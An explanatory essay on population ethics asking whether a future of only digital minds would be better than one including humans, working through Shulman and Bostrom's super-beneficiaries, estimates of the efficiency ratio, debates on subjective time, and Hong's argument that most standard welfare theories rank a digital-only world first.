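# Would a future of only digital minds be better than one that includes humans? The answers of welfare-based population ethics

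## What is being compared, and what makes one future better than another?

Population ethics is the part of moral philosophy that deals with who comes into existence, how many do, and how well their lives go. One of its newer questions concerns digital minds, which run on computer hardware instead of in a biological brain. If digital minds could live good lives using far less energy and materials than humans need, a future containing only digital minds might be better than one they share with humans.

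The comparison is between three worlds that a civilisation could create with the same stock of energy, matter and hardware: a human-only world, a digital-only world and a mixed world. The split of resources in a mixed world can be very uneven. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020), a draft paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, considers a world in which humans keep 0.01% of resources and digital minds get the rest.

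As an invented example, suppose a civilisation has 10,000 units of resources. Each unit yields one unit of well-being if it goes to humans and *k* units if it goes to digital minds. The efficiency ratio, *k*, is 1,000 in this example.

| World | Units to humans | Units to digital minds | Total well-being |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-only | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 |
| Mixed, 0.01% to humans | 1 | 9,999 | 9,999,001 |
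| Digital-only | 0 | 10,000 | 10,000,000 |

Every unit that moves from digital minds to humans lowers the total by *k* − 1, here 999. The loss is only about a hundredth of one per cent of the whole, but anyone who ranks worlds strictly by total well-being still has to put the digital-only world first. Shulman and Bostrom call a being with a very high ratio a "super-beneficiary", meaning that it is superhumanly efficient at deriving well-being from resources. They distinguish this from the more contested idea that some minds could have a higher moral status than humans, so that the same benefit would matter more when it went to them. The comparison of the three worlds depends only on differences in efficiency, not in moral status.

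### Who counts as human

Some digital minds would be new designs with no human original. Others would be uploads, copied from a particular human brain. Shulman and Bostrom describe uploads as very similar to biological human minds. Enhanced humans, by contrast, are biological people whose bodies or moods technology has altered.

Whether a digital-only future includes humans can depend on how "human" is defined. If uploads are human beings, a world of only digital minds might be full of humans, with human memories and family relationships, and humanity would not have ended, but if only biological organisms count, the same world contains no humans. Shulman and Bostrom endorse the principle that two beings with the same functionality and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever they run on, which makes it hard to rest much on the biological definition. They leave open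 whether an exact copy of a mind is a new person or another instance of the old one. If it is another instance, people alive today could move into a digital-only world instead of dying before it arrived, and the move might be good for them.

The ratio *k*, which compares digital minds with humans, could change if humans were enhanced. Shulman and Bostrom expect that advanced technology could make biological people much happier, but they think this may take more resources than designing happy minds from scratch, and that deep changes to a person's psychology could destroy the identity of the person they were meant to help.

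The simplest convention classifies biological humans, enhanced or not, as human and all minds that run on hardware, including uploads, as digital. It also gives the starkest version of the problem. A reader who regards uploads as human should find some digital-only worlds much less alarming than others.

### What it is for a life to go well

Philosophers use "well-being" for whatever is good for someone in itself. Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) points out that this excludes wealth, which is valuable only as a means to something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* sorts theories of well-being into three standard kinds. Hedonists hold that the best life for someone is the happiest. Desire theorists (or preference-satisfaction theorists) hold that it is the one that best fulfils the person's desires. *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being*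 quotes the usual definitions of these two theories, then proposes a broader taxonomy. On objective list theories, a life goes well to the degree that it contains certain goods, such as knowledge, friendship and achievement, and at least some of these do not depend wholly on the person's own feelings or attitudes.

These theories could imply very different things about how well a digital mind's life goes. Shulman and Bostrom imagine minds with preferences that are trivially easy to satisfy, such as that a particular red button be pressed at least once. If a mind wants only this and someone presses the button, its life has gone as well as it could on a simple desire theory. A hedonist would ask whether the mind enjoyed it. On most objective list theories, the life contains almost nothing good, since the mind has no friends and has achieved little. Some desire theorists would give the preference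 no weight, just as they give none to a man's obsessive desire to count the blades of grass on Princeton's lawns.

All this assumes that digital minds can have well-being. Shulman and Bostrom assume that a suitably built AI could be conscious, but note that some philosophers do not think moral status requires consciousness. If digital minds cannot have well-being, a digital-only world contains none, and any world of happy humans is better. A later section discusses the serious doubts about whether digital minds can have well-being; the discussion until then assumes that they can.

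### Better outcomes, and the information that settles them

An axiology is a theory of which outcomes are better than others. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) distinguishes this sense of "better" from "morally better", which applies to persons and acts. He says it would have been better if the Lisbon Earthquake had not occurred. That claim makes sense even though no one's wrongdoing caused the earthquake.

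Axiologies can rank outcomes differently given the same facts. *Population Ethics*, an introductory survey, compares a world of 100 people at well-being level 10 with a world of 200 people at level 5. On the total view, which ranks outcomes by the sum of well-being, the two are equally good, since each contains 1,000 units. On the average view, which ranks them by well-being per individual, the smaller world is better.

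Both views are forms of welfarism, the position that the value of an outcome depends only on the well-being of those in it. If everyone fares equally well in two worlds, but one also has a magnificent cathedral on an island that nobody will ever visit or hear about, a welfarist considers the two worlds equally good. Someone who thinks beauty has value even if nobody enjoys it will disagree.

Formal welfarism is stricter, holding that welfare levels are all the information needed to rank outcomes. *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft paper from the research organisation Forethought, illustrates the difference with two worlds of the same vast size. In Variety, people lead excellent lives that are very different from one another. In Homogeneity, everyone is a perfect copy of the best-off person in Variety. Many people would feel that Homogeneity had lost something. A formal welfarist cannot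 take that loss into account, because she considers only welfare levels, and these are at least as high in Homogeneity. She must either rank Homogeneity first or decline to rank the two worlds. A welfarist in the looser sense can hold that it matters what the lives are like as well as how well they go, and still deny that anything has value apart from the beings who have welfare.

This matters for humans because being human is not a welfare level. A formal welfarist who wants humans in the future must show that their presence improves the pattern of welfare levels, which looks hard when *k* is large. Any other welfarist can also consider whose welfare it is or what kind of life it belongs to, but must then explain why that should count.

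### Questions that are easy to run together

Even a settled ranking of outcomes would not by itself determine what anyone ought to do. Utilitarians derive the second from the first, since they hold that the only moral requirement is to maximise overall well-being, but other moral theories do not. Shulman and Bostrom observe that many deontologists, who hold that duties and rights constrain the pursuit of good results, think that giving all one's possessions to whoever would gain the most is more than duty requires, and that doing the same with other people's possessions is forbidden. Such a deontologist could agree that the digital-only world is the best of the three but deny that anyone ought to bring it about.

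Discussions of digital minds tend to slide between three questions:

- Would a digital-only world be better than a mixed one?
- Would it be good to create super-beneficiaries at all?
- May anyone displace the people who already exist?

The questions about creation and displacement can have different answers. Someone can, for example, welcome the creation of super-beneficiaries and still think a world is better when humans live alongside them. Nicholas Agar, whose argument Shulman and Bostrom report, opposes creating "posthumans" partly because he fears that meeting their claims would displace humans. A philosopher who sees no value in making new happy beings may be unable to rely on that view once someone else has made them, because they would then have interests like anyone else and the question would be how to share with them.

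Displacement also differs from the ranking of worlds because a digital-only future could come about in very different ways. It might follow a massacre, or a last human generation whose members lived long, happy lives and chose not to have children. An axiology that evaluates whole histories can rank these differently, since it counts the years of good life that the victims lost. Parfit makes the corresponding point about the average view. If it covered only the people alive after an act, it would absurdly favour killing everyone except the most ecstatic, but if it covers everyone who ever lives, the early death of someone with a good life counts against the outcome. At high values of *k*, however, a few billion lost human lifetimes could be a small part of the total. Someone who thinks the massacre plainly impermissible, however happy the digital minds that follow, will probably need a moral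 theory that does more than rank outcomes.

The comparison also depends on whether humans use resources that could have supported digital minds. In the table they always do. Suppose instead that some resource could sustain human bodies but was of no use to any computer. On the total view, humans living happily on that resource would make a digital world better, because they would add to the sum of welfare. The total view therefore counts against humans only where they compete with digital minds for resources, and there a defence of humanity has to show more than that human lives are good. On the average view, humans who were less well off than the digital minds around them would make the world worse even without competing for resources, because they would lower the average.

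### From the utility monster to digital minds

The problem predates the idea of building such minds. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined utility monsters, beings who gain far more from any sacrifice by others than those others lose. Utilitarianism seems to require that everyone be "sacrificed in the monster's maw", since that would produce the greatest total utility. Nozick thought this unacceptable and counted it against the theory.

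Parfit replied that nobody can imagine the monster's life, even dimly. In the example, billions of people live on starvation rations so that one being can have everything else. A small fraction of its resources would relieve a great deal of their misery, so this arrangement can produce the highest total only if the monster's life is millions of times as much worth living as the life of anyone we know. Parfit compared the gap between that life and the best human life to the gap between the best human life and that of a barely conscious oyster. He called the monster a "deep impossibility", meaning that it would require a major change in the laws of nature. He added, on the utilitarians' behalf, that if people really could imagine so god-like a being, their belief in their right to equality with it might begin to waver.

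In 1984 Parfit allowed that even a deeply impossible case could partly test a moral principle. Parfit (1986), in *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life*, says without this qualification that we cannot test a principle on a case we cannot even imagine. The first half of that essay summarizes the 1984 book, so he may have dropped the qualification for brevity. *Negative Utility Monsters* considers a version of Nozick's example in which the monster starts out in massive suffering. Intuitions may then reverse, and sacrifices on the monster's behalf may look reasonable. This weakens Nozick's appeal to intuition, but it applies only partly to digital minds, because a being in agony already exists and needs help, whereas much of the choice between the three worlds concerns beings whom nobody has yet made.

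Parfit's more lasting contribution was a version of the utility monster made up of many people instead of one. He compared ten billion people who have a very high quality of life with a population whose lives are barely worth living, and who in the 1986 essay have only "muzak and potatoes". If the second population is large enough, it contains more total well-being, so the total view ranks it higher. Parfit named this the Repugnant Conclusion and called the huge population "another Utility Monster". Unlike Nozick's monster, this one is easy to imagine, because it consists of a great many lives of a familiar kind.

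He did not think anyone could face such a choice in practice. Resources are limited, and Parfit notes that it takes many of them to raise each person to the point where life begins to be worth living, before they produce any surplus. But this obstacle is only technical, since different assumptions about resources would remove it.

Those assumptions may hold for digital minds. Shulman and Bostrom expect keeping a humanlike digital mind at a given standard of living to become far cheaper than doing the same for a human. Parfit's huge population repels people because the lives in it are drab. The digital minds that Shulman and Bostrom describe could be just as numerous but extremely happy, so rejecting the Repugnant Conclusion does not by itself give a philosopher an objection to a digital-only world. Population size is also only one of the nine routes to superhuman welfare that they list. Some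 of the others, such as more intense pleasure, would produce something closer to Nozick's original monster, the single being with an unimaginably good life. Shulman and Bostrom argue that having so many routes makes it more likely that at least one will prove open, without claiming that all of them will.

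## Why might digital minds get more welfare than humans from the same resources?

The size of the efficiency ratio *k* depends on how people build digital minds and on what makes a life go well. Of the nine routes that Shulman and Bostrom list, some work on almost any theory of well-being, others work on only one, and at least one is not obviously about efficiency.

### Cheaper lives

The most ordinary reason is the cost of living. A digital mind needs only hardware and power, not food, housing or transport, and it is not harmed by pollution, disease or ageing. Shulman and Bostrom therefore expect it to live much more cheaply than a human. This argument doesn't depend on what makes a life good, so it applies on nearly any theory that allows digital minds to have well-being.

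They imagine that the energy needed to sustain one human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year. That is 120 months of digital life instead of one month of human life. If a month of digital life is as good as a month of human life, *k* is 120, even though no digital mind is happier than a human.

The numbers are hypothetical. In *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, David Mathers complains that the paper offers hardly any evidence for the claim behind the numbers, apart from an allusion to falling hardware prices. He thinks people who speculate about the future often assume that digital subsistence will be cheap, and he thinks somebody should check whether it will be.

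Figures from Shiller (2026), *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, a report for Rethink Priorities, allow a rough check. Shiller uses Joe Carlsmith's estimate that matching a human brain takes about 10^15 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) per second. Nvidia's B100, a recent AI chip, can do 3.5 × 10^15 per second at 16-bit precision and draws 700 watts, so at best it could run three and a half brain-sized minds at 200 watts each. A human body runs on about 100 watts of food energy. On this comparison, *k* is about a half, and humans are more efficient. But humans use much more energy than they eat. Shiller puts world electricity production at around 30,000 terawatt-hours a year, or a little over 400 watts per person if shared equally. Using that figure instead of food energy would raise *k* to about 2.

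These figures are for current chips, but Shiller says that chips' energy efficiency is improving by around 40% a year. If that continued, a brain-sized mind would need only 1/120 of a human body's power after about sixteen years. Digital minds might also need less computation than brains. People born with only one cerebral hemisphere can function normally, and the cerebellum, which holds a large share of our neurons, contributes little to mental life, so Shiller suggests that 10^13 or 10^14 operations per second might be enough. At 10^13, the same chip could run a mind on 2 watts, and *k* would be 50 even if we counted only the energy in a human's food. If a mind needed no more computation than Llama-2 7B, a small language model that Shiller uses as another benchmark, *k* would be about 350.

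These estimates ignore cooling and assume that chips run at their peak rate. Brains also do not perform floating-point arithmetic, so comparing them with chips in those terms is only approximate. Still, a ratio of 120 looks attainable without exotic physics. The price of electricity seems to matter less than how small a mind can be while still having a life as good as a human's, which we cannot learn from chip data.

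### Faster lives

Computer clocks tick millions of times faster than human neurons fire. Shulman and Bostrom infer that a humanlike digital mind could think at least thousands of times faster than a human, given enough hardware. At a thousand times human speed, it would experience a thousand years of life in one calendar year.

It is tempting to multiply 120 by 1,000 and conclude that *k* is 120,000. But that charges the mind for the hardware it would need at ordinary speed while crediting it with the experience it gets at the higher speed. Shulman and Bostrom say themselves that speed costs hardware. They cite the economist Robin Hanson, who argues that doubling a mind's speed would take close to twice the hardware until it was running much faster than a human. If a speed-up of *s* multiplies costs by *h*, then

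*k* = 120 × *s*/*h*.

As long as *h* is close to *s*, *k* stays at about 120. Near the limits of the technology, *h* grows faster than *s*, and *k* falls.

Better chips can lead to a less obvious kind of double counting. They deliver more computation for the same energy, which can be used to run one mind faster or to run more minds at the old speed. A calculation that already counts this gain as less energy per mind should not count it again as extra speed.

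Speed still matters because it changes who benefits. A rich human gains little from another million dollars, but a digital mind could spend the money on running faster and get an almost proportionate amount of extra life. Spending the money on new minds might produce at least as much total welfare, but running faster would benefit someone who already existed. That matters a great deal on person-affecting views, which hold that an outcome is better only if it is better for someone.

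### Is subjective time the right measure?

Shulman and Bostrom assume that subjective time, not clock time, determines how much well-being a longer life brings. Rethink Priorities' *The subjective experience of time* makes the same assumption about animals. On this view, if two animals are in pain for the same amount of clock time, the one with the faster rate of experience has more moments of pain. The study estimates a chance of about 70% that species differ in this rate to a morally relevant degree.

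The philosopher Andreas Mogensen disagrees in *Welfare and Felt Duration* (2025). He argues that if two pains are equally intense and last equally long by the clock, the one that feels longer is not worse for that reason. He does not deny that species may differ in how they perceive time. Humans see a light flickering at around 60 flashes a second as steady, whereas the pied flycatcher, a small bird, can still see the flicker at well over 100.

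Mogensen reaches this conclusion by asking what the feeling of duration consists in. One theory is that time seems slow when our thoughts run fast compared with events around us. This could explain why a student whose steering failed at 60 miles per hour felt that the car took five minutes to stop, when it took a few seconds. But Mogensen sees no reason why a pain should be worse merely because the sufferer's thoughts run faster relative to the outside world.

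On another theory, conscious experience comes in discrete frames, like film, and an event feels longer if it takes up more of them. But some possible minds might have continuous experience. If an unbroken stretch of consciousness counts as one frame, then eight hours of pain would be no worse for such a mind than one second. Perhaps the number of frames matters because there are tiny gaps of unconsciousness between them, and a faster mind has shorter gaps. That would make its pain worse, but only up to a limit. If each frame lasts *x* milliseconds and each gap *y*, filling the gaps completely multiplies the pain by 1 + *y*/*x*. If frames and gaps are equally long, the pain doubles. For it to increase a millionfold, we would have to be conscious for only a millionth of our waking lives. This explanation also supports measuring pain by clock time, since the faster mind's pain is worse only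 because it fills more of it.

Many people favour subjective time because of cases like this one from Mogensen. Tiny probes record everything that happens in Simone's nervous system during her life. After she dies, people use the recording to simulate her life on computers, sometimes in less than an hour and sometimes over decades. Each simulated person has the same experiences in the same order and cannot tell how fast the hardware is running. It seems natural to say their lives feel equally good.

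Mogensen replies that whether the lives are indistinguishable depends on how we match the moments of one with the moments of the other. The lives are very different if we match moments by clock time, and matching them by subjective time begs the question by assuming that subjective time is what counts. We also can't treat two lives as equally good just because some matching makes them indistinguishable. Suppose one mind feels an unvarying pain for one second and another feels the same pain for two. We can pair each moment *t* in the first with the moment 2*t* in the second, and neither mind could tell the paired moments apart, yet the longer pain is surely worse.

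Mogensen also considers the argument that the simulations must be equally good because they carry out the same computation. He replies that Turing machines, the standard abstract model of computation, don't represent clock time, which he takes to be a known defect of the model as an account of the mind. This is his least persuasive reply, since a complete theory of the mind may have to include clock time even if clock time makes no difference to welfare.

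Mogensen's own view is also hard to accept in places. If pleasure and pain are measured by clock time, a simulation that runs through eighty years of Simone's life in an hour contains about one 700,000th of the pleasure and pain in the original, although the simulated person goes through everything that Simone did. Mogensen presents his argument as a challenge to anyone who thinks there is a better theory of subjective time, not as a proof that none exists.

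Measuring welfare by clock time would not restore the human advantage, but only change which digital minds were efficient. The table starts from *k* = 120 and assumes that costs are proportional to speed.

| Speed of the digital mind | Running cost | *k* if subjective time counts | *k* if clock time counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One thousandth of human speed | 1/1,000 | 120 | 120,000 |
| Human speed | 1 | 120 | 120 |
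| 1,000 times human speed | 1,000 | 120 | 0.12 |

If well-being is measured in clock time, the best policy is to run happy minds as slowly as possible, so that a moment of pleasure lasts for hours with almost no extra computation. It would be strange if a civilisation could multiply its well-being by slowing down its processors, and this is some evidence for measuring well-being in subjective time instead. The dispute also matters less for goods other than feelings. A mind that proves a theorem in a week has presumably achieved as much as one that takes ten years.

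### More pleasure

Two of the routes depend on pleasure being at least part of well-being. Shulman and Bostrom call the first "hedonic skew". Natural selection shaped human feelings to promote reproduction, not happiness, so our pleasures are limited. Food stops being enjoyable when we are full, boredom and tolerance make repeated pleasures weaker, and not everyone can enjoy high status at once. A designer could leave out these limits and give a digital mind long stretches of the pleasures that humans get only briefly.

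A mind that never tires of a pleasure might not work properly. Mathers worries that it might get stuck repeating that pleasure. A hedonist could accept this, since the mind would still be accumulating pleasure. But on some objective list theories, the best lives contain a balance of different goods, and a mind that never gets bored with one good has little reason to move on to another.

"Hedonic range", the idea that digital minds could feel pleasures more intense than any human brain can produce, is more speculative. Shulman and Bostrom support it with an evolutionary argument. If the intensity of a feeling corresponds to how strongly it drives behaviour, selection should have made feelings about as intense as the reproductive stakes warranted. An animal can lose far more in a few seconds than it can gain. Staying in a fire for a moment can deprive it of all its future offspring, whereas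 no single meal matters nearly as much, because starving takes weeks, and a minute of mating produces few surviving young on average. So we should expect the worst pains to be more intense than the best pleasures. An engineer who did not face these pressures could make a mind whose pleasures were as intense as our worst pains.

Even if all this is right, it only supports the possibility of pleasures as intense as the worst human pains. Shulman and Bostrom say only that bliss further outside human experience "might also be possible". The argument also assumes that intensity can be compared between minds, which Mathers doubts. He thinks one of the best accounts of such comparisons implies that every mind capable of pleasure has the same maximum intensity of pleasure. If that account is right, no digital mind could feel more intense pleasure than a human can.

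A commenter on his post suggests getting around this by starting with a digital copy of a human brain and changing it step by step, for example by making the neurons that cause pain more sensitive. If the same input hurts more after each change, we can rank the final mind's pain above the original's, although there may be no fact about how many times worse it is. The commenter adds that one person's worst suffering might be 20 times as intense as their greatest pleasure, and another's 40 times. No common scale could then give both people the same maximum, minimum and zero. Mathers concedes that this probably defeats the simple version of his proposal. Differences in hedonic range could still give digital minds more welfare, but we can't calculate *k* from a ranking without magnitudes.

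### Preferences that are easy to satisfy, or very strong

On desire theories, a mind can do well by having desires that take almost no resources to satisfy, such as a desire for a red button to be pressed. Shulman and Bostrom note that an advantage of this route over the hedonic ones is that a system might count as having preferences simply because they help to explain its behaviour, even if it is not conscious.

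Such preferences may not contribute to well-being. Even desire theorists who don't dismiss them may require that the person endorse them or feel joy when they are satisfied. Shulman and Bostrom reply that designers could meet these conditions too, by giving digital minds the usual human desires for love, knowledge and achievement and using few resources to satisfy them in virtual reality. That may well work, but if the theory requires joy, the route depends on digital minds being conscious. It also becomes similar to the cost-of-living route, since the savings come from virtual goods requiring fewer resources than physical ones.

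Making preferences superhumanly strong is harder, because it is unclear what that would mean. Economists usually measure preferences with von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, derived from a person's choices between gambles. Suppose Ann's utilities for a bad, a middling and a good outcome are 0, 1 and 4. She is indifferent between the middling outcome and a gamble with a one-in-four chance of the good outcome and a three-in-four chance of the bad one. A digital mind with utilities of 0, 1,000 and 4,000 would be indifferent between the same options. Multiplying all of someone's utilities by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, never changes a choice, so we can't infer from the larger numbers that the digital mind wants anything more than Ann does.

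Comparing the strength of different minds' preferences requires a common scale, which their choices alone do not provide. Some proposals give every agent an equal say, which mostly rules out super-beneficiaries of this kind. Shulman and Bostrom object that a digital thermostat might then count for as much as a person, and that equal weighting leaves out the emotional signs we normally use to judge how much somebody wants something. They also consider setting the weights by bargaining, but that comes close to "might makes right". Mathers points out that none of this is an argument that digital minds could have stronger preferences than humans. He seems right, and this route has the least support of the nine.

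### Objective goods and the size of minds

On objective list theories, digital minds might have more of whatever is on the list. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that they could know more than any human, start life with perfect moral motivation, and keep up more and deeper friendships for much longer. They also draw on the philosophers Thomas Hurka and John Tasioulas, who hold that the best achievements meet difficult goals through plans with many layers of sub-plans. A mind whose motivation and attention never flagged could carry out far more elaborate plans than ours. If well-being instead means flourishing as the kind of being one is, they think digital minds could at least equal humans, but they find it less clear what radically superhuman flourishing would be.

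Mathers again asks about balance, since a mind built to maximise achievement might have no time for friends. Getting more of a good might also take more resources. A vast intellectual project, for example, might need a vast computer. The argument works only if the value of these goods grows faster than the resources they require, or if digital minds can get ordinary amounts of them with fewer resources than humans. Shulman and Bostrom do not establish the first condition.

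The same issue arises more generally with "mind scale". Digital minds could be as simple as an insect's or could use more computation than all living humans put together. Larger minds use more resources and presumably have more welfare, so the best size depends on which grows faster. Suppose that a mind using *c* units of resources has *c*^*a* units of welfare. With 100 units of resources, a civilisation could build one mind that uses all 100 or a hundred minds that use 1 each. If *a* is 0.5, the large mind has 10 units of welfare and the small ones have 100 between them. If *a* is 2, the large mind has 10,000 and the small ones still have 100. Welfare grows more slowly than resource use in the first case and faster in the second, and medium-sized minds don't produce the most total welfare in either case.

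Shulman and Bostrom conclude that human-sized minds would get the most welfare from the same resources only if the relationship between a mind's size and its welfare happened to have a kink at our size, which would be a suspicious coincidence. They allow that it would be less suspicious on theories that tie the concept of well-being to human experience. Even if our size were ideal, our design might not be, since much of the cortex processes fine visual detail and blind people are no less conscious than sighted ones.

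This is an argument from probability, and nobody has measured *a*. If small minds produce the most welfare from the same resources, insects may already have a far greater total capacity for welfare than humans. Someone who finds that absurd has a reason to doubt either that welfare works this way or that such simple minds have any welfare.

### More minds, or minds that benefit more

Reproductive capacity is first on Shulman and Bostrom's list. Anyone with spare hardware can copy software exactly and almost instantly, so a population of digital minds could multiply within a fraction of a human lifetime. This holds on any theory of well-being, but Mathers objects that it does not bear on efficiency. Large numbers do not show that any one digital mind is a super-beneficiary, since that term describes how efficient an individual is. They also do not show that digital minds as a group get more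 from each unit of resources than humans do, because a larger group might simply be using more resources. Mathers allows that Shulman and Bostrom may have put the passage in the wrong section.

Copying could save resources because a copied mind is an adult from the start, whereas a human baby takes nine months to produce and many years to raise. But rapid copying could also make lives worse. Shulman and Bostrom expect competition to push wages towards the cost of running a digital mind, and owners to delete "obsolete" minds and replace them with newer ones. This could produce enormous numbers of short lives. If dying is bad in itself, and not only because it prevents further life, digital minds would then suffer more of that harm per year of life than humans do.

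Different moral theories need different versions of the claim:

- The total view needs only a higher yield for the group, and cheap living is enough for that.
- The average view needs each digital mind to have more well-being than a human, so cheapness does not help.
- Prioritarians give more weight to gains for those who are worse off, and critical-level theorists count only the well-being in a life above some threshold. Both need to know how a total is divided between individuals.
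- Sheer numbers matter most in disputes about votes and welfare payments, and for views that compare how much well-being whole groups have.

### What counts as one digital mind?

All but the first of these require a way of counting individuals, which is much harder for software than for humans. Shiller distinguishes four possible measures of the scale of digital minds: the number of individuals, the amount of computation, the amount of welfare, and the effect on society. He mostly uses the number of individuals, and he counts them by the roles they fill. If one model on one cluster of chips holds conversations as a hundred different virtual friends, he counts a hundred individuals. By "digital minds" he means systems with observable traits such as stable goals, a consistent personality and general intelligence, so his figures do not imply that any of them is conscious.

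He adds up the likely uses of such systems and gets a median of about 1.3 billion digital minds in 2050 and a mean of about 12 billion. His other method divides the available computing power by the amount that one mind needs, and the result depends heavily on that amount. In his moderate scenario for 2050, with 0.1% of computing power going to digital minds, the same hardware could support about 32 million minds at the human-brain benchmark or 23 billion at the Llama-2 7B benchmark.

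The number of digital minds can also be misleading because many would be idle most of the time. Shiller assumes that a virtual friend is active for six hours a week, so 28 of them would together be active for as long as one mind that never stopped. When he weights his estimates by activity and by how strongly each system shows the traits of a mind, different kinds of system dominate the total.

On the average view, the ranking can depend on whether the hundred virtual friends count as a hundred minds or as one. Suppose they have 1,000 units of well-being between them and a typical human has 50. The average is 10 if they are a hundred minds, which is less than the human has, but 1,000 if they are one mind. The total view gives the same ranking either way, because the total is still 1,000.

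It may not be clear from the hardware how many digital minds are running on it. Shiller (2025), in *How many digital minds can dance on the streaming multiprocessors*, points out that clusters running language models often interweave the computations for many different chats. Even if each computation would produce consciousness on its own, it is unclear whether the same holds when they are mixed together. Copies raise a related problem, which the total view cannot avoid. Bostrom argues elsewhere that two brains in identical states have two experiences rather than one, and that a computation running partly in parallel could even produce a fractional number of them. If so, *k* might depend on how much duplication engineers build into the hardware. Whether a second identical experience adds as much value as the first is a separate question.

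## Which standard theories rank a digital-only world first?

Nearly all standard welfare-based theories rank a digital-only world first. Hong (2024) argues briefly for this in *Group prioritarianism*, although he dislikes the result. He treats it as settled that sacrificing humanity to a utility monster would be wrong, and looks for a purely welfare-based theory that implies this. Before proposing his own, he explains why the existing theories do not.

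Hong starts by assuming that the resources needed to sustain one happy human could instead sustain ten super-beneficiaries, each with 100 times the human's well-being. The efficiency ratio *k* is therefore 1,000. He does not claim that such beings are possible, but sets the doubts aside to examine the hard case.

The argument uses a principle called Beneficent Replacement. According to this principle, replacing a happy human in any population with ten super-beneficiaries, who each have 100 times as much well-being as that human, makes the population better if nothing else changes.

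Suppose all the available resources go to 100 humans. Replacing one of them leaves 99 humans and ten super-beneficiaries, and replacing another leaves 98 humans and twenty super-beneficiaries. After 100 replacements, no humans remain, and the same resources support 1,000 super-beneficiaries. By Beneficent Replacement, each of these worlds is better than the one before. Hong also assumes that "better than" is transitive: if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. The last world is therefore better than every other world in the sequence, including those that contain both humans and super-beneficiaries.

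The argument is valid, so anyone who thinks a mixture would be better has to reject Beneficent Replacement, transitivity or the stipulated efficiency. Hong criticizes the most popular theories for implying Beneficent Replacement.

### The theories as formulas

We can check this by calculation. Let *n* be the number of individuals in a world and *w*₁, *w*₂, …, *w*ₙ their levels of well-being. The value of the world is then

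- on the total view, *w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *w*ₙ
- on the average view, the same sum divided by *n*
- on a prioritarian view, √*w*₁ + √*w*₂ + … + √*w*ₙ
- on a critical-level view with threshold *c*, (*w*₁ − *c*) + (*w*₂ − *c*) + … + (*w*ₙ − *c*)
- on a worst-off-first view, also known as maximin, the lowest of *w*₁, *w*₂, …, *w*ₙ.

Hong's square root is one example of a prioritarian formula. With it, raising someone's well-being from 0 to 1 adds 1 to the value of the world, while raising it from 99 to 100 adds about 0.05. Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, allow any strictly increasing, concave function, so each extra unit of well-being adds some value but no more than the unit before.

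Suppose a civilisation has 100 units of resources, and each unit can support either one human with a well-being of 1 or ten digital minds with a well-being of 100.

| Theory | Human-only: 100 humans | Half and half: 50 humans, 500 digital minds | Digital-only: 1,000 digital minds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 100 | 50,050 | 100,000 |
| Average | 1 | 91 | 100 |
| Prioritarian (square root) | 100 | 5,050 | 10,000 |
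| Critical-level, *c* = 0.5 | 50 | 49,775 | 99,500 |
| Critical-level, *c* = 2 | −100 | 48,950 | 98,000 |
| Worst-off-first | 1 | 1 | 100 |

The digital-only world comes first in every row, but how much better it is depends on the theory. It is 1,000 times as good as the human-only world on the total view and 100 times as good on the prioritarian view.

They agree because the digital-only world has more individuals and none of them is badly off. If we line up everyone in each world from worst off to best off, the digital-only world has the longest line, and at every position its individual has at least as much well-being as the one at the same position in either of the other worlds. Some egalitarians favour "rank-discounted" formulas, which give less weight to people further up the line. These formulas also rank the digital-only world first, as long as every weight is positive.

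The worst-off-first view ranks the digital-only world first, although strictly speaking it conflicts with Beneficent Replacement. The first 99 replacements make no difference, because somebody with a well-being of 1 is still there, and the last one raises the value of the world from 1 to 100. A refinement called leximin breaks ties by comparing the second-worst-off individuals, then the third, and so on. Tarsney and Thomas describe a version of leximin for populations of different sizes, on which adding people at some critical level makes a world neither better nor worse. On that version, every replacement is an improvement.

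Hong says that the average view implies Beneficent Replacement too. This is true at every step of his sequence, but not for every population. Consider one human with a well-being of 1 living among nine beings with a well-being of 1,000. The average is about 900. Replacing the human with ten super-beneficiaries at 100 lowers it to about 526, because ten lives well below the average pull it down more than one very poor life does. Even so, the average view ranks a world without the human above both of these, because the nine beings alone would average 1,000.

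On the critical-level view, a human contributes 1 − *c* and ten super-beneficiaries contribute 1,000 − 10*c*, so replacing the human with them improves the world as long as *c* is below 111. If the threshold *c* is 120, the human-only world ranks higher, with a total of −11,900 against −20,000 for the digital-only world. But it ranks higher only because it contains fewer lives, since at this threshold every life in either world makes that world worse. An empty world would be better still. Hong remarks that critical-level theorists with a threshold this high should be advocating extinction.

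### Why a cap on happiness does not help

Hong finds that Beneficent Replacement follows even if well-being beyond the best human level has no further value. Someone might hold that view because they think the argument gives super-beneficiaries too much credit for being extremely happy. If no life can count for more than 1, the human-only world is worth 100, the half-and-half world 550 and the digital-only world 1,000.

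The ratio is 1,000 because each unit of resources supports ten times as many lives and each life contains 100 times as much well-being. A cap removes only the advantage in well-being, and averaging removes only the advantage in numbers. Ranking worlds by average capped well-being removes both and gives all three worlds a value of 1, so there is no reason on this view either to replace humans or to keep them.

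Giving much more weight to the badly off doesn't work either, even though the humans are the badly off ones here. On one prioritarian formula, more extreme than the square root, a life with well-being *w* contributes *w*/(*w* + 1), which is always less than 1. Suppose the civilisation can use one more unit of resources in three ways.

| Use of the extra unit | Value added |
|---|---|
| Raise a human from 1 to 2 | 0.17 |
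| Raise an existing super-beneficiary from 100 to 1,100 | 0.009 |
| Create ten new super-beneficiaries at 100 | 9.9 |

Helping the human is about eighteen times as good as helping the super-beneficiary, although the super-beneficiary would gain 1,000 times as much well-being. But creating new super-beneficiaries is far better than either. Hong makes the general point that priority for the worse off can favour helping humans over helping existing super-beneficiaries, but not over creating new ones. The result holds for every increasing prioritarian formula on which a life at 100 has positive value, because ten such lives contribute more than one life at 1.

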